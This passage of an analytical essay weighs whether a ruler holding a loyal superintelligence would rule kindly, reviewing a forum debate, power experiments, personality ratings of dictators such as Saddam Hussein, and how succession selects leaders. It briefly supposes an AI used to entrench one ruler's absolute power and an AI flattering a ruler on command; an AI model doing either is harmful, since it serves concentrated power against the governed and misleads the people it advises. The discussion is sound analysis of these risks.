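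A loyal superintelligence would remove all of these causes. Nobody could overthrow the ruler it served, it would tell him the truth when he asked, and he could make his subjects rich at almost no cost. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, another forum post, argues similarly that abundance might leave most people well off even under the most extreme dictatorship.

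The best part of the argument is that a ruler with a superintelligence could help others a great deal while giving up very little. Suppose he cares a thousandth as much about a stranger's comfort as about his own. If he has to give up one unit of comfort to provide the stranger with one unit, he keeps it. If a superintelligence can turn his one unit into ten thousand for the stranger, those are worth ten units to him, so he gives, even though he cares no more about the stranger than before. This doesn't help with a ruler who gives strangers no weight at all or wants them to suffer.

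Herd also argues that the ruler would have decades or centuries to reflect, with an honest adviser at hand. The ruler would hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and would almost certainly ask the AI whether they had a point. He could order it to flatter him, but he would remember giving the order, which makes this harder than ordinary self-deception. In Herd's summary, secure power "probably purifies".

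He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one such ruler at 90 to 99 percent, and the chance that a ruler drawn from the people most likely to get control would be truly horrible at 1 to 10 percent. These are personal guesses, and he says he has spent limited time on the question and found almost no other close analysis of it. He doesn't recommend the arrangement and would rather nobody built such a system until people had better plans. He mainly compares one ruler with a world in which a great many people each have their own powerful AI. He says much less about a ruling committee, but he thinks a small cooperative group would have most of the same advantages and would probably be safer, because an exceptionally bad person would be less likely to gain full control.

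### The replies

Herd developed his position in a debate with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. They exchanged private drafts, revised them about ten times over a month to answer each other's arguments, and still disagreed at the end.

cousin_it's main example is also Leopold, who was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. Since the man was the same in both places, cousin_it concludes that abuse depends mostly on how much more power a ruler has than his subjects. A ruler with a superintelligence would then be the most dangerous of all. The example can't settle the matter, because Leopold had both more power and more to gain in the Congo. It also suits people who think institutions decide, since he faced a parliament in Belgium and ran the Congo as a private possession.

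A ruler with no need to exploit his subjects also has no need to keep them around. cousin_it points out that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour and treated them terribly. Herd would answer that settlers wanted their land, and that a ruler with whole galaxies to use wouldn't need anybody's. But cousin_it doubts that such a ruler would spend his surplus on existing people, with their faults, when he could create new beings he liked better. Even a well-meaning ruler might impose his religion or ideology on everyone.

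They also disagree about whether the ruler would hear the truth. cousin_it expects rulers to insist on a yes-man, and cites the US government's demand for unrestricted use of the AI company Anthropic's model. Herd replies that a system capable of superhuman strategy must be good at telling truth from fantasy, so it is unlikely to flatter anyone by accident. This doesn't answer cousin_it's objection, which is that rulers would ask for flattery. An aligned AI in the sense used here would flatter a ruler who wanted it to, and Herd concedes in a footnote that people avoid those who raise painful questions and will be tempted to order an AI to flatter them.

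A commenter on the debate argues that comfort makes people complacent. People often work hard to improve themselves because something is wrong with their lives and they can no longer distract themselves from it, but a superintelligence could supply better distractions than anyone has ever had. The commenter imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces difficulty only when he requests it, and few people would expect such a child to grow into a good man.

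The same commenter doubts that a long life would help. Suppose that each day there is a one in ten thousand chance that the ruler asks his AI to help him become a better person. Over a century, the chance that he asks at least once is about 97 percent. But he might first ask for something that prevents him from ever asking for moral help, such as a change to his own mind that removes his doubts. If he is equally likely to make either request on any given day, the chance that he asks for moral help first is only one half, however long he lives. If he is three times as likely to make the other request, the chance falls to a quarter.

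Even if the dictator asked, the answer would depend on the AI. It could truthfully tell him that he would be happier if he studied Confucianism, Christianity, or an ideology it had designed for the purpose. In a party state, the party's engineers would presumably have trained the system, so a dictator who had escaped his politburo might still get the party's doctrine from his AI adviser.

Another commenter points out that many people are already mostly safe from physical harm and still worry constantly about what others think of them, so a dictator might control culture to protect his reputation. Herd accepts that this worry would remain, but thinks it is much milder than the fear that rebels will torture one's family, and says the simplest way to be popular is to give people what they want. That seems right for a ruler who wants real affection, but a ruler who only wants applause can order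 people to applaud.

One commenter on Herd's essay calls the argument wishful thinking and compares it to saying that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The commenter argues that someone who hurts others whenever it brings a little profit or pleasure is already evil, and that removing one temptation doesn't change that. Herd answers that profit would no longer be a motive and that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism.

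No ruler has ever been completely secure, so no historical tyrant can refute the theory. A partial test is whether rulers become gentler as they become safer, and Stalin did not. Gill dates Stalin's dominance from as early as 1934, but the worst of the Great Terror came in 1937 and 1938. Herd could correctly reply that Stalin still feared plots and a German invasion, but then a ruler may need to be very safe before he becomes gentler.

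Herd's answer to the point about complacency also gives up part of his case. He writes in his essay that a ruler's values on taking power are unlikely to determine the long-term outcome, because the ruler will reflect and change. In the discussion, however, he says he doesn't expect anyone's values to change and that the average person's existing goodwill would be enough. This position is easier to defend, but it is close to the view that the ruler's character decides the outcome, because security would then help only under rulers who already wish people at least slightly well.

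### What power does to people in experiments

Psychologists have tested some of this by giving people power over others and recording how they use it. The researchers choose the leaders at random, so they can separate the effects of power from some people's tendency to seek it.

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues had business students in Switzerland divide real money. In their first experiment, 162 of 478 students became leaders. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had three followers, and some had a fourth option, to take an extra 150 while the followers lost 180 between them. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader took extra money at the group's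 expense.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, students first said what a responsible leader ought to do, and about 3 percent chose the selfish option. The researchers then made 168 students leaders for fifteen rounds and gave 72 of them more power, first by adding followers and then by allowing the greedier option. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47 percent of those with little power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty took less at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of added power. That effect was larger in people with high testosterone.

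These results are a problem for Herd's view. The leaders had little to fear, because they were anonymous and their followers couldn't refuse or retaliate. They also knew from the instructions exactly what each choice would do. Yet more power made them greedier. But generosity cost them money, so the experiments don't show how people behave when generosity costs almost nothing.

Temptation may also explain part of the effect, since the fourth option tripled the reward for selfishness. Adding followers left the leader's reward unchanged but cut each follower's loss from 60 points to 20. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may therefore have felt they were doing less harm to each person. They compare this to raiding the public treasury, where each citizen loses very little.

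Results from a different game give Herd some support. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, in which case neither gets anything. *Less power or powerless?* (2008) used a modified version and found that people offered less as the balance of power shifted in their favour, but offered more once the other person had no power at all. They apparently saw the situation differently when the other person could no longer bargain.

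The two findings are compatible. People may become more generous when the other side loses its last bit of power, but they become greedier when they have more options and can affect more people. A superintelligence would create both conditions, and neither experiment shows which effect would be stronger.

Other studies suggest that power mainly reveals what people were already like. *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* (2001) tested whether power makes people who care about others' needs think of responsibility, and people who treat relationships as exchanges think of self-interest. In an experiment by the psychologist Ana Guinote, described in Medical Xpress (2012), selfish people with power hoarded valuable tokens, while sociable people shared them. But the difference disappeared when the researchers used cues to prompt them to act differently. Powerful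 people expressed their characters more strongly, but their surroundings also swayed them more easily. *Does Power Magnify the Expression of Dispositions?* reviews findings on both sides. If this holds for rulers, how an AI adviser frames each decision could matter as much as the commenter feared.

The evidence on security is thin and mixed. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, a forum summary of earlier studies, reports that powerful people are hypocritical when it serves them, "especially when they feel secure in their power". Other researchers think threats to a person's position make selfish behaviour more likely, as Herd would expect. Many studies of power only ask people to imagine having it, and Bendahan and colleagues warn that participants in such studies may behave as they think the researchers want.

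Laboratory experiments can't reproduce anything close to absolute power. The student leaders in the Swiss experiments were about 21 on average, controlled at most three people and took home an average of about $59 in the longer experiment. The experimenters decided what the leaders could do, and ordering arrests was not an option. The game ended the same day, whereas Herd's prediction covers centuries. The students also hadn't spent thirty years rising through a party, a process that might favor ruthless people.

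### Security for one ruler and for several

Svolik argues that colleagues who can remove a leader restrain him, but Herd argues that the possibility of removal is a large part of what makes leaders cruel. A politburo that can dismiss its general secretary keeps him afraid, and its other members have reason to fear him and one another. They may also compete for rank long after they have everything else they want, while a dictator with no equals has less need to compete.

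Herd therefore prefers a small group only if the AI is set up so that no member could gain from a power struggle, for example if it would refuse any order directed against another member. Without that, a committee might stay for years in the position that is most dangerous according to Herd's argument, where each member is powerful enough to frighten the others and none of them is safe. A single ruler could pass through that stage faster, though probably by purging his colleagues.

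Herd accepts that security does nothing to improve a committed sadist, and by his own numbers a group is not automatically safer from one. If each member independently had a 5 percent chance of being a truly horrible person, a committee of ten would include at least one about 40 percent of the time. Such a committee would be far worse than a single ruler if any member could command the AI alone, but far better if every major order needed a majority.

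## How common dark and sadistic traits are among dictators

The 5 percent in that example is only an illustration. Nobody knows what share of dictators, or of the men on their politburos, are truly horrible people, because such men don't take personality tests. Psychologists have to assess them at a distance. They have done this for a fair number of elected politicians but very few dictators, and they have hardly ever assessed sadism.

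### Assessing someone who won't take the test

The oldest method is psychobiography, in which one writer interprets a life from speeches, letters and witnesses. *Understanding Madmen* (Coolidge, Davis and Segal, 2007) describes two such studies of Hitler, which the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, obtained in 1943. Walter Langer, a psychoanalyst, judged him a neurotic close to psychosis. Henry Murray, a psychologist who worked from similar sources, listed the classic symptoms of schizophrenia but, with many qualifications, put his overall personality in the normal range. Both men predicted that he would kill himself, although they disagreed about his diagnosis.

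American psychiatrists have a particular reason to be wary of profiling leaders they haven't examined. In 1964 a magazine published psychiatrists' descriptions of the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater as a megalomaniac. The American Psychiatric Association now forbids its members to comment on a person's mental health without an examination or consent. Smith, Hachen and colleagues recount the episode in their 2025 scoping review of research on dark traits in politicians.

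An informant inventory uses a questionnaire instead of a single interpreter. People who know the subject, or have studied him for years, rate how well each of a long list of statements describes him. Researchers compare the result with scores from a sample of ordinary adults and report it as a T score, on which the average adult gets 50 and each standard deviation is 10 points. A score of 70 or more may indicate a disorder. If scores followed a bell curve, about 2 percent of people would reach 70 and one in a thousand would reach 81, but scores for a trait like sadism probably don't follow one closely.

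In ordinary life, informants' answers match people's own accounts anywhere from poorly to well, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.80 across 17 studies. The method can also work to some extent for people who have died. Before the Hitler study, the psychologist who designed its questionnaire had his grandmother's three daughters fill it in about her, ten years after her death, and their answers correlated at 0.56.

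Expert surveys collect less information about each leader but cover many more leaders. Scholars of a country's politics answer a few questions about a candidate, and the researchers average the answers. Averaging reduces the effect of one scholar's grudge but doesn't correct a prejudice that most of the scholars share.

### Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il

One small group of psychologists in Colorado has produced nearly all the measurements of sadism in dictators. They wrote to 19 academics who had each studied Hitler for at least ten years. Eight replied, and five completed the 225-question survey. One who declined said he would be guessing too much. The group recruited 11 Iraqis to rate Saddam. To rate Kim Jong-il, they recruited one South Korean psychiatrist who had published on the Kims, and offered him or her $100. *Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?* (Coolidge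 and Segal, 2009) compares the three sets of T scores.

| | Hitler | Saddam Hussein | Kim Jong-il |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informants | 5 historians | 11 Iraqis | 1 psychiatrist |
| Sadistic | 75.9 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| Paranoid | 78.4 | 79.3 | 77.8 |
| Antisocial | 77.8 | 77.4 | 74.1 |
| Narcissistic | 76.9 | 74.2 | 76.0 |

All three men score well above 70 on every scale in the table, and sadism is the highest personality score for both Saddam and Kim. The same six of the 14 scales are the highest for each man.

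These scores are less reliable than they look. The five historians agreed well across all 38 scales in the questionnaire (a median correlation of 0.72) but only moderately on the 14 personality scales (0.55), and one of them agreed only weakly with the rest. Their sadism scores were closer, ranging from 68 to 83. Even so, historians read the same documents and one another's books, so they could agree and all be wrong. Coolidge and colleagues accept that agreement doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. As a severe test, they suggest asking Nazi sympathisers and Holocaust deniers to fill in the same questionnaire.

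Coolidge and Segal say that the 11 Iraqis knew Saddam "intimately", for a median of 24 years. Smith and colleagues describe such informants more loosely, as people with lived experience of a leader. That might mean only that they lived under Saddam, whose presidency also lasted about 24 years. The Kim study has the most obvious weakness, because it relied on a single informant whose bias nobody can estimate. No one has checked whether questions written for Americans mean the same thing when applied to a North Korean, either.

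Another problem is that the scale can count rulers as sadistic even if they don't enjoy anyone's pain. It comes from sadistic personality disorder, which American psychiatrists put in an appendix to their diagnostic manual in 1987 and later dropped. A person qualified by meeting four of eight criteria, and only one of them was taking pleasure in suffering. Others included using violence to dominate someone, humiliating people in front of others and getting one's way by frightening them. Almost any dictator who governed by terror would come close to qualifying.

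Results for an elected politician point to the same problem. In a study that Smith and colleagues summarise, 219 American voters filled in a shorter version of the questionnaire about Donald Trump after the 2016 election. Clinton voters put him in the 99th percentile for sadistic personality, and his own voters put him in the 98th. Few people would knowingly vote for someone who enjoys others' suffering, so his supporters' answers are easier to explain if they were rating how roughly he treated opponents in public.

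### Comparisons with other people and other leaders

Whether dictators' traits are unusual depends on whom they are compared with. The pooled estimates given earlier put psychopathy at between 1.2 and 4.5 percent of adults, depending on the measure. *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports higher rates among prisoners: 16 percent of men in the United States, and close to 8 percent of men and 2 percent of women in England and Wales. Most convicted criminals are therefore not psychopaths, so a dictator's crimes alone are weak evidence that he is one. Sadism has no accepted base rate for such a comparison.

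Even elected leaders can score above the public on some psychopathic traits. *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) estimated these traits in 42 presidents from a general personality test. 121 biographers and other experts completed the test, describing each president as he was in the five years before he took office. The average president scored 0.74 standard deviations above the public on the core features of psychopathy, such as guiltlessness and glibness, which would put him above about three-quarters of people. He was also somewhat bolder than the average person, but about as impulsive and antisocial.

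Lilienfeld told Scientific American that boldness alone doesn't make someone even a partial psychopath. A dictator could be colder than most citizens but no colder than an ordinary president. The experts agreed least about the core features (a correlation of 0.31), which are closest to malevolence.

In *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, Nai and Toros (2020) compared autocrats with other politicians. They used ratings by more than 1,800 scholars of 157 candidates in elections around the world between 2016 and 2019. About six scholars rated each candidate, answering two questions per trait on a scale from 0 to 4. Nai and Toros classed 14 candidates as autocrats because observers commonly describe them that way, including Putin, Erdoğan, Orbán, Modi, Netanyahu and Trump. These 14 averaged 3.05 on psychopathy, against 2.15 for the other candidates, and also scored higher on narcissism (3.39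 against 2.77) and Machiavellianism (2.83 against 2.18).

The gap in psychopathy is larger than the published effect size of 0.67 standard deviations. Nai and Toros use a formula meant for two groups of equal size, but their groups have 14 and 143 people. With a formula for unequal groups, the same test result gives a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations.

The 14 autocrats that Nai and Toros studied all ran for office in countries with competitive elections, so the study covers nobody like Kim Jong-il and no member of a Chinese politburo. It also didn't measure sadism. Political bias may have affected the ratings, because all 14 were on the right and the scholars who rated them leaned somewhat to the left. When Nai and Toros compared the 14 only with other right-wing politicians, the gap in psychopathy shrank from 0.90 points to 0.50. The scholars didn't know who would be classed as an autocrat,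 but they had presumably read the same news coverage as the observers who applied the label, and it may have influenced both groups.

For *Nuclear psychopathy?* (Smith, Graña and colleagues, December 2025), 149 experts rated 13 leaders chosen for their central roles in the Suez, Cuban missile and Yom Kippur crises. Each leader received about 12 ratings on a 33-item psychopathy scale. The high scorers came from different political systems. They stood out for dominance, self-importance and disruptive behaviour, but even on those traits their average ratings were moderate, between about 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers call the estimates preliminary. The scale measures psychopathy, so the results provide little evidence about sadism.

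A 2004 study by Haviland and colleagues comes closer to comparing good leaders with bad ones. Of the 42 contemporary and historical leaders it covers, the 13 controversial ones resembled a psychopathic profile more than the 29 respected ones did (0.21 against −0.14 on average). However, deciding who is "respected" involves much the same judgement as deciding who seems psychopathic.

The review by Smith and colleagues, which summarises Haviland's work, shows that there is little other research. They looked for studies published in English since 2002 on dark traits in real politicians and found 40. Half were about the United States and six about Germany, and most of the dozen international ones dealt with election candidates. Only five touched on sadism, and those covered only Hitler, Saddam, Kim Jong-il, Trump and Joe Biden.

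Hardly anyone has tested the men around a dictator, who would matter a great deal if a party controlled the AI. The closest evidence comes from inkblot tests that psychologists gave to leading Nazis after the war. According to Coolidge and colleagues, the only striking similarity among 21 Nuremberg defendants was high intelligence, with 17 of them in the top 5 percent. Inkblots are a crude instrument, and a varied group can still include several cruel men. But the result doesn't support the idea that the leaders of a murderous regime must all have the same disorder.

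### What the record says about pleasure in suffering

The questionnaires don't clearly distinguish enjoying cruelty from using it, so it helps to look at what particular rulers did. A high death toll is poor evidence that a ruler enjoyed cruelty. Cruelty that gained him nothing would be better evidence, especially if he hid it from the people it might have frightened.

Stalin signed lists naming tens of thousands of people, most of them marked for execution. In January 1939 he reminded regional party officials by telegram that the Central Committee had allowed the police to use "physical pressure" on prisoners. These documents show him using terror as a tool of administration. The stories that he enjoyed it come from his enemies, mostly at second hand. Trotsky wrote that Kamenev, another Bolshevik leader, had told him Stalin's idea of happiness was to plan revenge on an enemy, carry it out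 and go to bed. Alexander Orlov, a secret police officer who defected, described Stalin laughing helplessly while the head of his bodyguard mimicked an old comrade, Zinoviev, begging for his life, but Orlov was in Spain at the time and could not have seen it.

Each story is weak evidence on its own, but they fit the reported order, mentioned earlier, that victims' loved ones should watch the torture. If Stalin was a sadist, he probably enjoyed revenge on people he knew. There is much less reason to think he enjoyed the suffering of peasants he never met.

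The evidence on Mao points more to indifference to suffering than to sadism. In 1951 he proposed a quota for executing counter-revolutionaries of roughly one for every thousand people. His doctor, Li Zhisui, wrote that when a child acrobat fell and was badly hurt during a show, Mao went on talking and laughing, though other members of Mao's staff have disputed Li's book. Other evidence could suggest sadism. In 1927 Mao wrote with approval of peasants who paraded landlords through the villages in paper hats. He also let Liu Shaoqi, the former head of state, die in 1969 after long mistreatment, when Liu was no longer a threat to him. Mao may have done this out of spite, as a warning to others or through neglect.

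Saddam Hussein staged his best-known act of cruelty for an audience. In July 1979, days after he became president, he had the names of dozens of alleged plotters read out at a party meeting, and guards led the men from the hall one by one. He smoked a cigar and dabbed at his eyes. He then made surviving party leaders join the firing squads, and he circulated a film of the meeting. Enjoyment alone doesn't explain why he circulated the film, but it was useful as a warning, and the shootings made his colleagues share the guilt.

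*Psychological Profile of Saddam Hussein* (Immelman, 2003) calls him "unmoved by human suffering". Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who profiled foreign leaders, considered him a malignant narcissist but also a "judicious political calculator", according to History News Network. Sadism was the highest of his 14 personality scores on the Iraqis' questionnaires, but neither quoted phrase describes someone who wants suffering for its own sake. His elder son Uday seems a clearer case of sadism. Former footballers said that he had them beaten and imprisoned after defeats, which was unlikely to help them win.

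Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda from 1971 to 1979, enjoyed humiliating people. In 1975 he had white businessmen carry him into a reception on a chair. Henry Kyemba, his health minister until 1977, wrote that Amin boasted of eating human flesh and insisted on being left alone with the bodies of victims. The boasts are weak evidence, because Amin liked to shock people, and Kyemba, who was writing in exile, had good reason to think the worst of him. If the stories are true, they show a morbid interest in death, which makes sadism more likely but doesn't establish it, because a corpse can't suffer.

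Pol Pot is the hardest of the five to explain. From 1975 to 1979, between 1.5 and 2 million Cambodians died under his government, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the population. At its central prison, S-21, interrogators tortured thousands of people into confessing to imaginary plots before guards killed them. Yet people who met Pol Pot remembered a soft-spoken man with a pleasant smile, and former pupils remembered a kind teacher who was fond of French poetry. In 1997 he told the journalist Nate Thayer that his conscience was clear.

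Pol Pot may have been malevolent and hidden it exceptionally well, or he may have been a fanatic who believed the country was full of traitors and left the torture to others. His government kept the S-21 prison secret, so it can't have existed mainly to frighten the public. But it was useful to the leadership because the confessions seemed to confirm the conspiracies they already believed in. The second explanation seems more likely, because there is no good evidence that Pol Pot visited the prison or dwelt on what happened there. If so, a man with no visible taste for cruelty led one of the deadliest governments of the twentieth century relative to its population, and a test for sadism would not have kept him from power.

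Stalin, Mao, Pol Pot, Amin and Saddam all used cruelty to rule. Stalin and Amin plausibly enjoyed other people's suffering. It is uncertain whether Saddam did, and there is little direct evidence that Mao or Pol Pot did.

### Why nobody can give a rate

Almost everyone who rates a famous dictator already knows what he did. Coolidge and colleagues therefore told the historians to describe Hitler only as he was before he became chancellor in 1933, but conceded that separating the earlier man from the later one was most likely impossible. If raters infer a dictator's sadism from his atrocities, the sadism score can't help explain them.

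An early judgement of Saddam suggests that later ratings of him depend heavily on the crimes he went on to commit. Al Majalla's *Saddam Hussein* quotes a British government report of November 1969, written before most of those crimes, which called him a "presentable young man" and suggested that "responsibility may mellow him". Nobody working from that report would have given him a T score of 81 for sadism. The later ratings could still be right, since the diplomats may have misjudged him, as Chamberlain did Hitler.

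Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Perception of Foreign and National Political Leaders in Russia*, Russian respondents rated Hitler lowest for morality but put Stalin near the middle. Ukrainians or Poles would probably have rated Stalin differently.

A separate problem is that studies of narcissism in rulers seem to leave out unremarkable dictators, such as a general who ran a small country for six years and then retired. *Child, family, and narcissistic political leadership* mentions earlier work on the narcissism of Caligula, Stalin, Saddam Hussein, Genghis Khan, Attila the Hun, Mussolini and Napoleon.

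Suppose 10 of 100 dictators are sadists. Six of the 10 sadists become notorious, and so do six of the other 90. Anyone who studies only the notorious ones will find that 6 out of 12, or half, are sadists, although the true share among all 100 is 10 percent. If raters who know about the crimes also mistake two of the six notorious non-sadists for sadists, the apparent share rises to 8 out of 12, or 67 percent.

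The odds of sadism among notorious dictators equal the odds among all dictators multiplied by how many times more likely sadistic dictators are than others to become notorious. In the example, the odds among all dictators are 1 to 9 and sadists are nine times more likely to become notorious, so the odds among notorious dictators are even. The more strongly someone believes that sadism leads dictators to commit atrocities, the more they should expect a list of famous tyrants to exaggerate how common it is.

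Rating every dictator on a full list could correct for this, but no one has done it. The Colorado psychologists assessed only two leaders, Saddam and Kim Jong-il, from the 280 regimes that Geddes and colleagues classified. Their data are compatible with a rate below 1 percent, if both men were sadists and no other leader was, and also with a rate of 50 percent.

### A study that would settle it

On the existing evidence, national leaders, including elected ones, probably score above the public on coldness and self-importance, and elected strongmen probably score above other politicians. At least a few dictators seem to have been cruel beyond any political need. Althaus and Baumann's premise that malevolent people reach the top of authoritarian states more often than chance would predict is therefore plausible, more so for psychopathy than for sadism. But nobody can yet say whether the chance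 that a dictator is sadistic is closer to one in a hundred or one in three.

Better evidence would have to start from a complete list of dictators, from which researchers could draw 140 at random. If about 10 percent of the sample were sadists, the true figure would probably be within five percentage points of that. For each dictator, researchers would add an elected leader from the same decade and a colleague from the dictator's own politburo or junta. The comparison with colleagues matters most for the choice between one ruler and a party, because it would show whether other members of the ruling group were any kinder than its leader.

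Archivists who took no part in the rating would prepare a file on each person's life before he took power. For a colleague who never took power, the file would stop at the same date. The archivists would remove names and anything that revealed what happened later. Five raters from different countries would read each file and score three traits separately: pleasure in suffering, indifference to it, and cruelty used as a means. They would then guess whose file it was. If those who guessed correctly gave harsher scores than those who didn't, the difference would show how much a leader's reputation affects his rating. The study would require 2,100 ratings, roughly twice as many as Nai and Toros collected, and each would take far longer.

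Some files would be thin, because a junta leader from a poor country may have left little except an army record and an official biography.

Even good raters would also overestimate how common a rare trait is. If 14 of the 140 dictators are sadists and the raters are right about 90 percent of the people in each group, they would identify about 13 of the 14 sadists but also mislabel about 13 of the other 126 dictators. They would therefore put the rate at 18 percent instead of 10, and half the people they labeled sadists would not be. To correct for this, the researchers would have to mix in files on people known from independent evidence to be sadists and files on people known not to be, and count how often the raters got them wrong.

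## How routes to power select leaders

Nobody has done that study, so the best available clue to a ruler's character may be how he came to power. Rulers have taken power by force, inherited the throne, served as a dictator's chosen deputy or spent thirty years rising through a party. Some of these routes should favour callous people more than others.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose 1,000 people want to rule a country, and each has a single score that combines everything that would help them win, including energy, luck and friends in the army. The scores follow a bell curve, and the highest scorer takes power. On average, the highest of 1,000 scores is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the score has a correlation of 0.3 with a dark trait such as callousness, the winner's expected callousness is 0.3 × 3.24, or about 0.97, standard deviations above the mean.

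The chance of getting an extreme person rises faster than the average does. Only 2.3 percent of contenders are more than two standard deviations above the mean on the trait. The winner's trait has a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of about 0.95 (the square root of 1 − 0.3²), so he has about a 14 percent chance of being above that threshold. The table shows how this chance changes with the correlation.

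| Correlation between score and trait | Winner's expected trait | Chance he is above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.32 | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 14% |

The number of contenders matters less. With a correlation of 0.3, a contest among a million people would only double the chance, to about 29 percent, and a contest among ten would still leave it between 5 and 6 percent.

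Colleagues with a veto can undo much of this. If they recognise half of the contenders who are above two, reject them and turn to the next in line, the 14 percent falls to about 7.5 percent. If they recognise nine in ten, it falls to about 1.6 percent, lower than the figure for a person picked at random. But a veto doesn't help if the colleagues don't mind the trait or are too frightened to act.

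The leader's colleagues may not mind the leader's trait, because they rose through the same contest. If the next nine contenders become the winner's politburo, their expected trait is about 0.78 standard deviations above the mean, and each has roughly a 10 percent chance of being more than two standard deviations above it. A party that promotes everyone by the same standard would therefore have a politburo only slightly milder than its leader.

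The correlation of 0.3 is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one for dictators. Research on business gives a rough idea of how uncertain it is. *Dark Personalities in Power* (Carson 2022), a master's thesis on Stalin's rise, cites studies that put psychopaths at 16 to 21 percent of chief executives and business leaders, compared with about 1 percent of the population. If an executive were the best of 1,000 contenders, the 16 percent would imply a correlation of about 0.44. But the 1 percent is close to what the strictest checklist finds. If the studies of executives used a looser test, the broader population estimate of 4.5 percent given earlier is a better comparison, and the implied correlation is only about 0.22.

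### Civil wars and coups

The correlation is probably strongest in an armed struggle, where reluctance to kill or betray is a serious handicap. Carson argues that people with dark traits do best where leadership brings large rewards, the rules are vague and nobody punishes lying or worse misconduct. His example is a country that has just come out of a war, with a weak government and no free press. His argument is mostly a hypothesis, because he draws largely on research about companies and tests it on a single ruler whom he already had reason to think malevolent.

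Civil wars and coups select for somewhat different leaders. A rebel leader has to keep thousands of people fighting for years, so he needs a cause, good organisers and some ability to inspire loyalty. Recklessness is likely to get him killed. Mao was at war for most of the two decades before he took power in 1949. A coup may need only a few dozen officers and one night of secrecy, so a man who commands the right troops can succeed without a popular following. Amin was head of Uganda's army when he overthrew President Obote in January 1971, while Obote was abroad.

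In both cases, position and luck weaken the link between a leader's character and his rise to power. Most officers who are ruthless don't command soldiers near the palace. Some officers who attempt a coup act out of fear. Amin, for example, had reason to think that Obote was about to arrest him.

Leaders who seize power also have to survive attempts to take it from them. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that leaders who took office irregularly were much more likely to lose it irregularly than leaders who took office by regular means, of whom 14.5 percent lost it that way. The coup leaders who last are therefore the ones who were good at detecting plots or quick to kill suspects. They may be more suspicious, and perhaps crueller, than the average coup leader.

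### Sons, brothers and crown princes

Inheritance by the eldest son hardly selects for character. He gets the throne whether or not he wants it, so his chance of having an extreme dark trait should be close to the 2.3 percent for a random person. Rousseau complained that people had accepted the risk of being ruled by children, monsters and imbeciles to avoid disputes over the choice of good kings. Although inheritance doesn't select for merit, it has the advantage of not favoring ruthless people.

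An heir is somewhat more likely than a random person to resemble his father, because he shares his father's genes and upbringing. Althaus and Baumann cite evidence that genes influence malevolent traits. If the father is two standard deviations above the mean on such a trait and the correlation between fathers and sons is 0.2 (another illustrative figure), the son's expected score is 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, and his chance of being more than two above is about 5 percent. The founder's cruelty would mostly disappear within a generation unless the son learned it at court.

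A ruler who names an heir creates a rival, because the heir attracts allies who want favours from the next ruler. The heir also has a reason to seize power early, since the ruler might choose someone else or outlive him. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952. Naming nobody is also dangerous, because officials expect a fight when the ruler dies and some may strike first.

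An heir who is much younger than the ruler has time to wait for the throne. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested whether having such an heir made kings safer, using data on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture (inheritance by the eldest son) with election by the elite and with agnatic seniority, in which the throne passes to the ruler's oldest brother before any of his sons. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic rivals murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

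| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign (years) | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap to successor (years) | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

If a king of 50 is going to live to 70, an heir 22 years younger, such as a son, will inherit at 48. An heir only ten years younger, such as a brother, will have to wait until he is 60, so he has much more to gain from a coup.

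The differences could have another cause. For example, kings who imposed primogeniture may already have been strong. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore also compared periods within the same state, using the 12 states that changed their succession rules. The risk of deposition at any given time was still about 66 percent lower under primogeniture than under election. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to lose the throne as those succeeded by sons. This comparison is weaker because a coup partly determines who succeeds the king, and rivals who overthrow him have good reason to keep his son off the throne.

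They conclude that a king was safer with no clear heir than with an heir about his own age. They also checked 44 later monarchs in nine mostly Arab states and found that none who ruled under primogeniture had lost his throne to a coup. The sample is small, and only three of the states practised primogeniture.

This evidence is about how long kings lasted, not how kind they were, though there are some hints about their competence. According to *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, election and inheritance by brothers produced adult monarchs who were better prepared for battle. Kokkonen and Sundell found that primogeniture at first made foreign enemies more likely to overthrow a king, perhaps because it put inexperienced or inept men on the throne, and became an advantage only after two or three centuries.

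When power passes within a family in a modern dictatorship, the father usually chooses his successor. Kim Jong-un was a younger son, and his eldest half-brother died in exile. A choice among three sons can't select very strongly. Even if the father's criteria had a correlation of 0.3 with a dark trait, the chosen son would on average be only about 0.25 standard deviations above the mean on that trait. For two centuries the Ottoman system was harsher, because a prince had to win something close to a coup as well as inherit. *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies* (Sharman, 2023) describes how princes raced to the capital when the sultan died, and whoever won over the court and army had the others killed.

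### When rules make waiting worthwhile

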